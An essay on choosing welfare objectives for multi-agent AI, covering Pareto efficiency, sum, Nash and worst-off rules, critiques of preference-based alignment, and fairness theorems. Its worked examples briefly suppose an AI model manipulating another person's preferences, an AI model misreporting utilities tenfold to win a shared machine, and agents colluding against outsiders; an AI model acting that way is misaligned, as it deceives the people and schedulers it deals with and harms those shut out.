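# Welfare Objectives for Multi-Agent AI Beyond Preference Satisfaction

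## Agents, preferences and Pareto improvements

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI systems that act in a shared environment and respond to one another. Each is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. One principal can run many agents, as when a company sets a dozen copies of a language model to work on the same software. Agents can also have different principals, who may want different things. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a funding call from 2026, most systems running today are still teams under a single principal, but systems with many principals are beginning to appear.

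Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a small market of AI agents in April 2026. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded on behalf of the company's San Francisco staff for a week, with an AI agent on both sides of each deal. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a 100-dollar budget. Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell, what they hoped to buy, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. It is not obvious how to judge whether such a market did well. A count of deals would include bad ones, and a total of the gains would not show who got them. Anthropic wondered from the start whether stronger models would have an advantage.

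It is easier to judge how well a group of agents is doing when they all serve one principal, because they do well to the extent that they achieve that principal's goal. When there are several principals, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents loyal to their own principals can still end up in conflict if those principals' interests diverge. (Game theorists call a situation in which principals act through agents a delegation game.) So someone has to define what counts as the whole group doing well, and in practice this is often an engineer. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the engineers who automate power grids, roads and water supplies as making decisive assumptions about what society wants, mostly out of industry habit.

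### Preferences and utility

The usual starting point is what each person prefers. A preference is a comparison between two outcomes. Ana may prefer $x$ to $y$, prefer $y$ to $x$, or be indifferent between them. The standard theory assumes that she can compare any two outcomes and that her comparisons are transitive, meaning that if she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $y$ at least as much as $z$, then she likes $x$ at least as much as $z$. Under mild further conditions, a utility function $u$ can represent her preferences by assigning a number to each outcome so that $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$.

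So far the numbers show only the order of preference, but they gain more meaning once Ana also compares gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between getting outcome $B$ for certain and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of her favourite outcome and a one-in-four chance of her least favourite. If her favourite has utility 4 and her least favourite has utility 0, then $B$ has utility 3. The choice of 4 and 0 was arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of Ana's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, describes the same preferences equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. So we can't conclude that Ana and Ben are equally well off just because each has a utility of 3.

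Preference satisfaction is the view that a person fares better the more the world matches what they prefer, and utility measures that match. Philosophers have long doubted this view, but most of the mathematics of group decisions was built for it. It is also convenient because some judgements about a group require no comparison between people. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that at least one person prefers and nobody disprefers. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes.

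### Two people and one machine

Ana and Ben each have an AI assistant, and they share one machine with a morning slot and an afternoon slot. Ana's assistant can take both slots, Ben's can take both, or they can take one each. If both assistants send work to the machine at the same time, the jobs clash and neither gets done. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests a similar situation, in which one agent's jobs have already filled a shared computing queue when a second agent arrives.

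The table gives the players' utilities, which game theorists call payoffs, and three ways of combining them.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has both slots | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben has both slots | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| They split | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| They clash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Pareto test shows that a clash is bad, because moving from it to any other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-efficient. Moving from Ana having both slots to the split takes Ana from 4 to 3, so it is not a Pareto improvement, however much Ben gains. The test therefore cannot distinguish a fair division of the day from an arrangement that shuts Ben out.

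Some versions of the test are even weaker. Hall and colleagues require only that society prefer $x$ to $y$ when every person is strictly better off under $x$. The split beats the clash by that standard, but Ana having both slots does not, because Ben gets 0 either way.

### The sum, the product and the worst-off

To choose among the efficient outcomes, a designer needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns facts about individuals into one ranking of outcomes for the group. Hall and colleagues restate a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, some function of the individual utilities reproduces the entire ranking, so the designer needs no other information about the outcomes. There must be at least three outcomes, and the ranking must respect the weak Pareto requirement just described. The order of any two outcomes must depend only on how people evaluate those two, and small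 errors in the utilities must not change the ranking abruptly. Under welfarism, the position that the ranking depends only on individual utilities, two outcomes are equally good if each person has the same utility in both, even if one came about by agreement and the other by a trick.

The theorem leaves open which function to use. There are three standard candidates, which Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, trace to different thinkers. Jeremy Bentham and later John Harsanyi stand behind the utilitarian sum:

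$$W_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i u_i(x)$$

John Nash's work on bargaining lies behind the product of everyone's gains over some benchmark outcome $d$, usually what happens if no agreement is reached:

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(x) = \prod_i \big(u_i(x) - u_i(d)\big)$$

And John Rawls inspired the rule that judges an outcome by whoever fares worst in it:

$$W_{\text{worst-off}}(x) = \min_i u_i(x)$$

With the clash as the benchmark, the split ranks first under every rule, scoring 6 by the sum, 9 by the product and 3 by the worst-off rule. This agreement is partly luck, and it depends on treating the numbers in the table as comparable across people.

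The sum of utilities depends on how each person's utility is scaled. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but Ana having both slots is then worth $40 + 0 = 40$ and the split $30 + 3 = 33$, so a designer who maximises the sum gives her both slots. Any factor above three has the same effect. The sum makes sense only if the designer can compare changes in utility across people, so that one more unit for Ana counts for as much as one more unit for Ben. The designer doesn't need to know who is better off overall, because adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities raises every total by 5 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

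That addition changes which option the worst-off rule favours. With Ben's utilities raised by 5, Ana having both slots gives (4, 5) and the split gives (3, 8). Ana is now worse off than Ben in both cases, so the rule favours giving her both slots. To apply the rule, a designer must be able to tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. Hall and colleagues point out that such comparisons of level would equally permit a rule based only on the median person's utility, or on the best-off person's. The worst-off rule follows only if the designer also requires that shifting a benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never makes things socially worse.

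Neither change affects how the Nash product ranks outcomes. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, and adding 5 to Ben's utilities also adds 5 to his benchmark, so the addition cancels out. The calculation therefore requires no comparison between people. When utilities can't be compared across people, however, the only rules that meet all the conditions of the theorem are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking becomes everyone's. (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is a related result for preferences that carry only an order.) The Nash product avoids dictatorship by violating the condition that a comparison of two outcomes should depend only on those outcomes, since it always depends on the benchmark as well.

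This is a drawback because benchmarks can be unfair. Suppose Ana and Ben have ten hours of machine time to divide, and each values every hour at 1. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, the Nash product is highest when each gets five hours. Now suppose Ana can also destroy five hours that Ben already has on another machine if talks fail. Ben's benchmark drops to $-5$, and the product $x(15 - x)$, where $x$ is Ana's share, is highest when she gets seven and a half hours. Her share rises by half even though she never carries out the threat.

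Hall and colleagues consider households with solar panels on a power line that cannot carry everything they generate, so the grid operator must order some of them to cut back. With the same line and the same sunshine, the choice of rule changes how much each household loses. If a lost unit of power means the same to every household, the operator uses the sum and minimises the total power lost. If the operator cannot verify how much a cut hurts each household, it uses the Nash product, with a complete cut-off as the benchmark, and counts each household's loss relative to what it may still generate. If the operator can only tell who is hit hardest, it uses the worst-off rule and makes the largest individual cut as small as possible.

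Summing costs is the most popular choice in engineering, but Shilov and colleagues think people do it too casually. They argue that costs may be hard to compare for several reasons. Some are hard to estimate, such as the effect of a water allocation on a farm's harvest. Others are subjective, such as the value of an hour to different travellers. People can also exaggerate the costs they report. Shilov and colleagues list long waits for ride-hail passengers in remote areas as one result of careless summing. These passengers presumably cost more to serve, so they lose out when the goal is to minimize total cost.

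None of the rules helps when the situation is symmetrical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a page from an online course, uses a game in which two friends want to go to a concert together but disagree on which one. Going to the Bach concert together gives them payoffs of (2, 1), going to the Stravinsky together gives (1, 2), and going separately gives both nothing. The two concerts tie under the sum, product and worst-off rules, so the friends need a coin toss or a convention to choose between them.

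### Joint welfare as the target of Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the research field that has dealt most directly with these situations. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the field and defined its scope as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They distinguished this from aligning one AI system with one human, which they described as a "vertical" problem with a clear principal. The core problems of their field were "horizontal", involving several principals whose preferences all deserve consideration. The paper took the agents' fundamental preferences as given.

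Dafoe and colleagues also thought that the problem was fairly well defined and unambiguous for any particular situation and set of agents. The shared machine example suggests that this is about half right, because it is clear that Ana and Ben should avoid the clash but not which other outcome they should reach. Dafoe and colleagues were less definite about that choice, writing of a planner who pursues "some notion of social welfare" without saying which.

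Later documents keep the same target but formulate it differently. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a situation where interests partly overlap. This definition is broader than everyday usage because it covers an overfished lake as well as a war. In another respect it is oddly narrow, because in the shared-machine example it counts only the clash as a conflict, and not an arrangement in which Ana's assistant uses the machine all day, every day.

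*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) defines social welfare as the unweighted sum of the agents' payoffs and proves that, under certain conditions, contracts and incentives fall short of the highest achievable total. Its measure of the shortfall therefore counts a unit of payoff the same whoever receives it.

Other work stays close to the Pareto criterion. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli defines cooperation problems as situations in which rational agents miss mutually beneficial outcomes. Her list of agent properties worth studying has separate entries for striving for higher social welfare and looking for Pareto improvements. They should be separate because, in the shared machine example, an assistant could search diligently for Pareto improvements and still have no reason to leave Ben a slot. In *A Science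 of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026), Tewolde scores groups of AI agents from 0, where everyone acts selfishly, to 1, the cooperative outcome. The theorem behind the work concerns outcomes that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

The main change since 2020 is greater wariness about who is in the group. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, warn that agents may reach outcomes that benefit all of them while harming people outside the game, as when sellers collude on prices. Tewolde's later article asks evaluators to check who benefits and who bears the costs. That is sensible. Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement depends on whose preferences are included, a limit that is separate from the problem of comparing utilities. If a neighbour called Carla also needs the machine, and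 nobody has recorded her preferences, the split between Ana and Ben may look efficient and leave her with nothing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation says it aims to increase the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all", and that it wants to encourage capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. It appears to consider the choice of welfare formula open. It granted Ariel Procaccia at Harvard $233,264 for 2024 and 2025 to study how an AI system could serve a whole group of stakeholders, comparing voting and Nash welfare.

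### What the numbers could stand for

All these formulas turn a number for each person into a ranking, whatever the number measures. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. On experience theories, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are good, so something that never affects a person's experience can't affect their welfare. On desire theories, what matters is whether people get what they want, even if they never find out. Cassel and colleagues work with these two families and note that they are hard to tell apart in practice. An agent that gives up computing time may be helping another reach its goals or sparing it a bad experience. On the third family of theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, commonly including health, knowledge and friendship. Suppose Ben's computing job runs overnight exactly as he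 wished, but he moves abroad without ever seeing the results. He is better off on a desire theory, his welfare is unchanged on an experience theory, and on a list theory the answer depends on what the job was for.

Preference satisfaction is a desire theory of welfare. It became the default in work on multi-agent AI largely, it seems, because game theory already used utilities. A designer who prefers another theory can still maximize the sum of welfare or the welfare of the worst-off individual, but measure welfare differently. Other designers may want to stop assigning numbers to individuals and instead judge the group by how its members behave or what they are free to do.

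### Three tests for any measure

A designer needs to know how any measure ranks outcomes when people's interests conflict. The Pareto test does not rank the three efficient outcomes in the shared-machine example against each other. The sum, the product and the worst-off rule do, but each requires either a comparison between people or a benchmark.

A designer also needs a way to measure utility. It can't be observed directly, and asking people to report it gives them an incentive to misreport. If the machine's scheduler maximises the sum of reported utilities, Ben's assistant can multiply its reports by ten and get him the machine for the whole day. Hall and colleagues discuss replacing reports with quantities that an operator can observe. Nobody can misreport these, but the resulting allocation may be fair only under the designer's model of people, which may not match the people affected.

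An AI system could also improve its score by changing what people want. Preferences that the system being judged can change are called manipulable preferences. Suppose Ana's assistant, over some weeks of friendly messages, persuades Ben to care only about how much Ana gets done. Ben's payoffs now equal Ana's, so giving her both slots yields (4, 4), the split still yields (3, 3), and the other two outcomes yield (0, 0). Giving Ana both slots is now the only Pareto-efficient outcome, and it also ranks first by the sum, the product and the worst-off rule, even though Ben's own work never runs.

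## Objections to preference satisfaction, and the cost of giving it up

Once Ana's assistant had changed what Ben wanted, every formula put the outcome that shut him out at the top. A designer could try to ban that kind of persuasion and otherwise go on using preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the trouble goes deeper. They describe the dominant approach to AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as "preferentist", a word they borrow from the philosophy of welfare. The approach consists of four theses:

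- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with several people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

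They present these as separate but related views, and think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Only the last view is about groups, but it inherits the weaknesses of the others. For example, if a utility function misdescribes Ana, combining it with Ben's won't correct the error.

### Utility functions as descriptions of people

Nobody thinks that people always choose what they prefer, so researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually allow for error. The most common model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option $c$ grow with its expected utility:

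$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the chooser is. When $\beta$ is zero, choices are random, and as it grows, the chooser becomes almost certain to pick the best option. If Ana's $\beta$ is 1 and she faces two options with utilities 3 and 2, she picks the better one about 73% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes follow patterns. People respond to how a choice is framed, and they mind losses more than they value equal gains. A model that treats all error as random noise will mistake some of these patterns for preferences.

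Another objection is that people can't rank everything. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equal, an extra hundred dollars on one side would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent her position, because it would assign each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A ranking also omits her reasons, and an AI system that doesn't know why she prefers one option to another will guess badly about options she has never considered.

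The best defence of the thesis is its record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it "wildly successful", since modern economics rests on it and law, sociology and cognitive science have all borrowed it. Utility functions are also compact, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and still give little guidance in a new situation. Richer formats, such as a range of utilities instead of a single number, capture more detail but are harder to use. One number per outcome is probably good enough for two people dividing a day on a machine. The objection is stronger when an AI system has to weigh political freedom against material security for a whole population.

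### Utility as a standard of rationality

Perhaps people ought to have utility functions even if they don't. The main argument for this is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If she holds $z$, a trader can sell her $y$ for $z$ and a penny, then $x$ for $y$ and a penny, then $z$ for $x$ and a penny. She now has $z$ again but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. Similar arguments support the other axioms of expected utility theory, and anyone who obeys all the axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

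The argument is weaker against people who merely have gaps in their preferences. Say Ana has a job offer $A$ in the free but poor country and can't rank it against an offer $B$ in the rich but unfree one. She swaps $A$ for $B$, since she has no preference against doing so. Then she swaps $B$ for $A^-$, which is job $A$ with a hundred dollars less pay, because she can't rank those two either. She ends up with $A^-$ when she could have kept $A$. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and others, she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse $A^-$ and keep $B$, and nobody could exploit her.

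They add that many utility functions are too hard for any realistic computer to maximise, and that the theory rules out very little, since even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. For a measure of welfare, though, I think the most important gap is that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are worth satisfying, so even a sadist can obey every axiom.

### Serving one person, and serving several

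The thesis about a single principal treats Ana's preferences as fixed, complete and independent of her situation. But she may want one thing as a parent and another as an employee, and it is unclear which an assistant should match, or what it should do when her preferences change. The best defence of the thesis is that the alternatives look worse, because an assistant that departs from what Ana wants has to follow somebody else's view of her good. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes the economist John Harsanyi on preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants.

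Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the thesis about several principals, arguing that the sum of everyone's stated preferences may not track anyone's welfare or what is morally acceptable. People also have reasons to misreport their preferences, as Ben's assistant did when it multiplied its reports by ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each AI system with norms that the people affected could agree on. The defence is that a group that ignores its members' preferences can end up with an outcome they all like less. This is the Pareto principle, which is supported by a theorem but runs into difficulty when people wish each other harm.

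### Hostile preferences

The utilitarian sum counts a hostile wish like any other. Chang discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose removing the minority would lower each of its members' utility by 1,000 units and raise that of each member of the majority by 1 unit. Removal would then increase total utility if the majority were more than a thousand times larger. Another philosopher, R. M. Hare, replied that such cases are fantastic because no real bigot's desire is that intense. Chang answers that the desire needn't be intense, because a large enough majority can make up for weak feeling.

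The Pareto test rules out any change that harms a member of the minority, but it also rules out any change that leaves a hostile person worse off by their own preferences. Imagine an AI system that can hand out twenty cakes to Bob and nine heretics, but only if nobody ends up worse off by their own preferences. The heretics care only about their own cake. Bob likes cake too, but each cake a heretic receives bothers him as much as a cake of his own pleases him. If everyone gets two, Bob gains 2 and loses 18, so he objects. If Bob gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 and loses 9, and everyone is better off. This is a Pareto improvement, but Bob gets more than half the cakes because he dislikes the others. If each heretic's cake bothered him nine times as much as his own pleased him, the nine heretics could have at most two cakes between them.

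Some people will not trade at all. Suppose Bob believes that anyone with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and thinks it would be better to have no powerful AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave is a heretic who would rather have no powerful AI than be punished. A powerful AI that punishes Dave is worse for him than no powerful AI, and one that spares him is worse for Bob. A single pair like this is enough to prevent any powerful AI from being a Pareto improvement on having none, however much it benefits everyone else.

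Bob objects to the AI's conduct in sparing heretics, so his objection stands even if he loses nothing because heretics already go unpunished today. Similarly, many people think worse of a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown than of a bystander who can't swim, though the swimmer drowns either way.

A designer could refuse to count such preferences. Harsanyi did this, despite his commitment to preference autonomy, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone and so gives nobody a duty to help with malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do or get, and even personal preferences that grow out of them. Chang thinks this goes too far, because it would ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling and treat their effort as a waste to be reduced. He would count people's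 moral views about how they themselves should live, but not their views about how others should live. Under that rule, Bob may avoid heretics but has no claim to have them punished.

A designer who excludes some preferences has already abandoned welfarism. Chang takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In one outcome, a government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, the poor person gains just as much utility by torturing the rich one, who loses just as much as from the tax. A welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good, but a designer who excludes sadistic preferences does not.

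### Preferences on reflection

Another way to deal with Bob is to ask what he would want if he knew more and thought harder. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Bob's wish may depend on a mistaken belief about what God commands. It may also clash with other things he cares about, such as living peacefully with his neighbours, and fade once he notices the conflict.

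Many people like Bob might change their minds, but the Pareto test requires all of them to. The wish to see wrongdoers punished need not rest on a factual error, and someone could hold it as a basic value that no amount of information would change. A process of reflection that removed every such value from billions of people would have to be very powerful, and Bob might not recognize the person it produced as himself.

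Idealised preferences pose a dilemma even when nobody is a fanatic. Suppose a donor wants to benefit Ben and can either pay for his holiday or give the money to a hospital in a country he will never visit. Ben, fully informed and after long thought, asks for the hospital. A donor who believes that welfare consists of pleasant experiences will conclude that the holiday is better for Ben, but buying it imposes the donor's idea of a good life on him. This is more awkward for people who think there are no facts about what is good for someone beyond what people value. They can't say that the donor is right and Ben is wrong, so they have to accept that the donor's view prevails only because the donor controls the money.

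To avoid imposing anything on Ben, the donor could define Ben's welfare as whatever he would want on reflection. But then everyone else's reflective wishes count in the same way, including their wishes about strangers. If enough people on distant planets want a particular person to suffer, the donor has to arrange it, even if they never find out. It is also unclear whose wishes to include. A factory run by software that turns metal into paperclips behaves as if it prefers paperclips, but it seems odd to think that anyone owes it paperclips.

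Neither option is comfortable, but limited imposition seems easier to accept. A donor can respect a very wide range of preferences, refuse to satisfy cruel ones, and admit that the refusal expresses the donor's own values. A designer who adopts this position can no longer claim to serve everyone's preferences neutrally.

### When people hold different beliefs

Hostile preferences can make Pareto improvements too rare. Differences in belief create the opposite problem, because they allow Pareto improvements that a simple sum of utilities will miss. Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences obey expected utility theory and respect the Pareto principle, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His result assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) shows what follows when people assign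 different probabilities.

Return to the shared machine, and suppose that Ana is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow while Ben is 90% sure it will stay dry. The weather makes no difference to their work. They could agree that Ana gets both slots if it rains and Ben gets both if it doesn't. By her own lights, Ana can expect $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 3.6$, and Ben can expect the same by his. The split gives each of them 3, so both prefer the bet. (In Critch's version a robot divides a cake, and the bet is worth 27 to each player against 20 for an even split.)

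A scheduler that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. Let Ana's weight be $r$ and Ben's $1-r$. Once the weather is known, giving Ana both slots scores $4r$, splitting them scores 3, and giving Ben both scores $4(1-r)$. The scheduler therefore gives Ana both slots if $r$ is above three quarters, gives Ben both if $r$ is below one quarter, and splits them in between, regardless of the weather. At exactly three quarters, giving Ana both slots ties with the split, so the scheduler could let the weather break the tie, but Ben would still never get more than 3. Whatever the weight, at least one of them does worse than under the bet.

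Critch proves that a machine with a Pareto-efficient policy must use each person's own beliefs to estimate that person's utility, and must also shift its weights towards whoever predicted its observations better. After an observation $o$, it maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[u_A \mid o] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[u_B \mid o]$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability that Ana gave to $o$ beforehand. Suppose the weights start out equal and it rains. Giving Ana both slots scores $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 4 = 1.8$. The split scores $0.45 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.5$, and giving Ben both scores 0.2. So Ana gets the machine, as they agreed. If the two had shared the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and Harsanyi's fixed sum would have been correct.

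The consequences are stranger when two countries share an AI system for decades, because the country with the worse forecasts gradually loses its say over what the system pursues, even on questions unrelated to forecasting. Critch accepts this as necessary for efficiency, since both countries would have agreed to it in advance. He assumes that each country knows exactly what the other believes and has already taken it into account, which he admits is unrealistic.

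Such unanimity may not deserve respect. The bet yields a total of 4 whatever the weather, while the split yields 6. Ana and Ben both prefer the bet only because each expects to win it, and they can't both be right. If the true chance of rain is one half, each gets 2 on average from the bet and would have done better with the split. A designer who refuses to run the bet violates the Pareto principle as Critch applies it, but could truthfully tell Ana and Ben that the bet is bound to leave one of them with nothing.

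### A theorem in defence of utilities

A designer persuaded by these objections might score outcomes partly on something other than preferences, such as whether people were treated fairly. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) give probably the strongest reply in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They prove that, under a mild-looking condition, any measure of social welfare that depends on something besides individual utilities will in some cases rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers.

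The proof is short. Let $W$ be the designer's measure.

1. Since $W$ does not depend only on utilities, there are two outcomes, $a$ and $b$, that give each person the same utility but have different scores. Call the one with the higher score $a$, so $W(a) > W(b)$.
2. Start from $b$ and give everyone a small amount $\varepsilon$ of something they all want. Call the result $b_\varepsilon$. Everyone prefers $b_\varepsilon$ to $b$. Each person is indifferent between $a$ and $b$, so everyone also prefers $b_\varepsilon$ to $a$.
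3. Suppose that $W$ is continuous in this good, meaning that its score doesn't jump when the amount changes very slightly. Then $W(b_\varepsilon)$ approaches $W(b)$ as the gift shrinks. Because $W(b)$ is below $W(a)$ by some fixed distance, a small enough gift leaves $W(b_\varepsilon)$ below $W(a)$ too.
4. The measure therefore ranks $a$ above $b_\varepsilon$, although everyone prefers $b_\varepsilon$.

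Suppose a designer adds up Ana and Ben's utilities from sharing the machine and awards one extra point if they freely agreed to the outcome. An agreed split scores $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$. A split reached through a trick scores 6 if each of them still has a utility of 3 after counting their feelings about the trick. If the tricked split also gives them extra machine time worth 0.1 each, it scores 6.2. The designer still chooses the agreed split, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the tricked one.

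Kaplow and Shavell aimed the theorem at a wide range of views, including that punishments should fit crimes and that rewards should follow merit. In a reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) also name the proposal to judge policies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. The theorem therefore covers many of the measures that a designer might want to use instead of preferences.

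The theorem rests on several assumptions. There must be some good that everyone wants more of, and pairs of outcomes between which everyone is exactly indifferent. The measure must give each outcome a score that doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available. It must also be continuous, and this assumption has drawn the most criticism. Woo (2018) calls it problematic and proves a version of the theorem from a weaker condition, which prevents a social evaluation from magnifying small errors. The weaker condition is harder to reject, particularly for an AI system that has to work with rough estimates of what people want.

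Kaplow and Shavell's theorem takes people's preferences as given. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang pointed out in 2003 that it covers a society with one fixed set of utility functions, and doesn't by itself require the same formula for social welfare when those functions differ. Kaplow and Shavell agreed but thought this irrelevant, since the principles they were attacking already give weight to things other than utility within a single society. The point is more relevant to AI systems that can change what people want, because the theorem doesn't establish whether such a change is an improvement.

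### Fairness below unanimity

Chang answers an earlier version of the theorem by putting the Pareto principle first and letting fairness settle everything else. The designer starts with any ranking of outcomes by fairness and gives each person a right to the fairest one. If everybody prefers another outcome, they can all waive that right, and the preferred outcome moves above the fairest one. Less fair outcomes that have not moved up stay below it. The designer then repeats the procedure within each group until every outcome has a place. The final ranking has no cycles and never puts an outcome above one that everybody prefers, yet it depends on more than utilities.

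In the shared machine example, this procedure ranks the agreed split above the tricked split when Ana and Ben each get the same utility from both. If the tricked split gives them both even slightly more machine time, the procedure ranks it higher instead. This jump violates the continuity assumption, so the proof doesn't apply.

Kaplow and Shavell objected that a trivial saving could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. They also imagined two policies that differ only by two pennies for one person, so that everybody gains under the first but that person loses a penny under the second. They thought it odd for fairness to matter only in the second case. Chang replied that the cases differ in kind, because there is no conflict for a principle of fairness to resolve unless someone is asked to make a sacrifice. Anyone who loses, even by a penny, is entitled to ask for a justification.

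This is a good answer in principle, but in practice it is sensitive to small estimation errors. An AI system might estimate that everyone gains a thousandth of a unit when one person actually loses that much. Under Chang's procedure, that error determines whether fairness counts at all. A designer could require a clear margin before treating a gain as unanimous, but would then sometimes reject a real Pareto improvement.

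### Sen's prude and lewd

Rights can conflict with the Pareto principle too, as Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd person reads it, or nobody does.

The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd enjoy it. The lewd would most like the prude to read it, because he finds the thought of the prude's discomfort entertaining. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

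Now suppose that each has a right to decide whether he himself reads the book. The lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society should rank "the lewd reads" above "nobody reads". The prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads" should rank above "the prude reads". But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle "the prude reads" should rank above "the lewd reads". The ranking goes in a circle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks above it.

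Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold in every case. Some unanimous preferences exist only because people want to meddle in each other's lives, and he thought society could sometimes refuse to act on them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard preferred to change the rights so that people can give them up by agreement. The prude can then promise to read the book in return for the lewd's promise not to, and both get what they want. Chang sides with Gibbard, arguing that stopping two adults from making this deal would itself be illiberal.

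Sen replied that the deal would be hard to enforce, since the lewd can't easily check that the prude is really reading. Chang treats this as a practical obstacle that doesn't affect whether the deal would be good. But Sen also observed that the two might decline to trade because they believe in minding their own business, even though trading would make both happier. Their refusal violates the Pareto principle if a preference is what would make someone happier, but not if it is whatever they choose after considering everything, since then they don't both prefer the trade. According to the philosopher Zamora Bonilla, Hun Chung proved in 2019 that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even under more sophisticated assumptions.

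Sen's example also shows that Chang's procedure can reverse the order of two outcomes when a third becomes unavailable, even though nothing about the two has changed. Suppose the fairest outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences about their own reading, so the lewd reads and the prude doesn't. Both would rather the prude read, so the procedure ranks "the prude reads" first and "nobody reads" last. But if the book is in a language the lewd doesn't know and can't learn, only those two outcomes are left, and the procedure ranks "nobody reads" above "the prude reads", because the prude no longer has a reason to waive his right.

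Kaplow and Shavell called this kind of dependence absurd. Chang's rejoinder, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), defends it as a natural result of letting people trade their rights, since what the prude will agree to depends on what the lewd could otherwise do. That is reasonable for a judge who has no control over the options. It is riskier for an AI system that helps decide which options exist, because the system could change the ranking of two outcomes by adding or removing a third. Chang allows for people who can make an option available by giving something up, but a system that creates options to make one outcome rank above another is a harder case.

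### Working without the Pareto principle

A designer who wants to count something besides utilities, and wants a continuous score for each outcome, has to accept that the system will sometimes choose an outcome that all its principals like less than another available one. The designer can control the size of this loss. In the example with one extra point for agreement, if Ana and Ben would lose equally, the system will give up at most half a unit of utility for each of them to get an agreed outcome instead of a tricked one. With ten points, it would give up as much as five units each. The designer can therefore calculate the maximum loss from the weight on fairness and tell people before they sign up.

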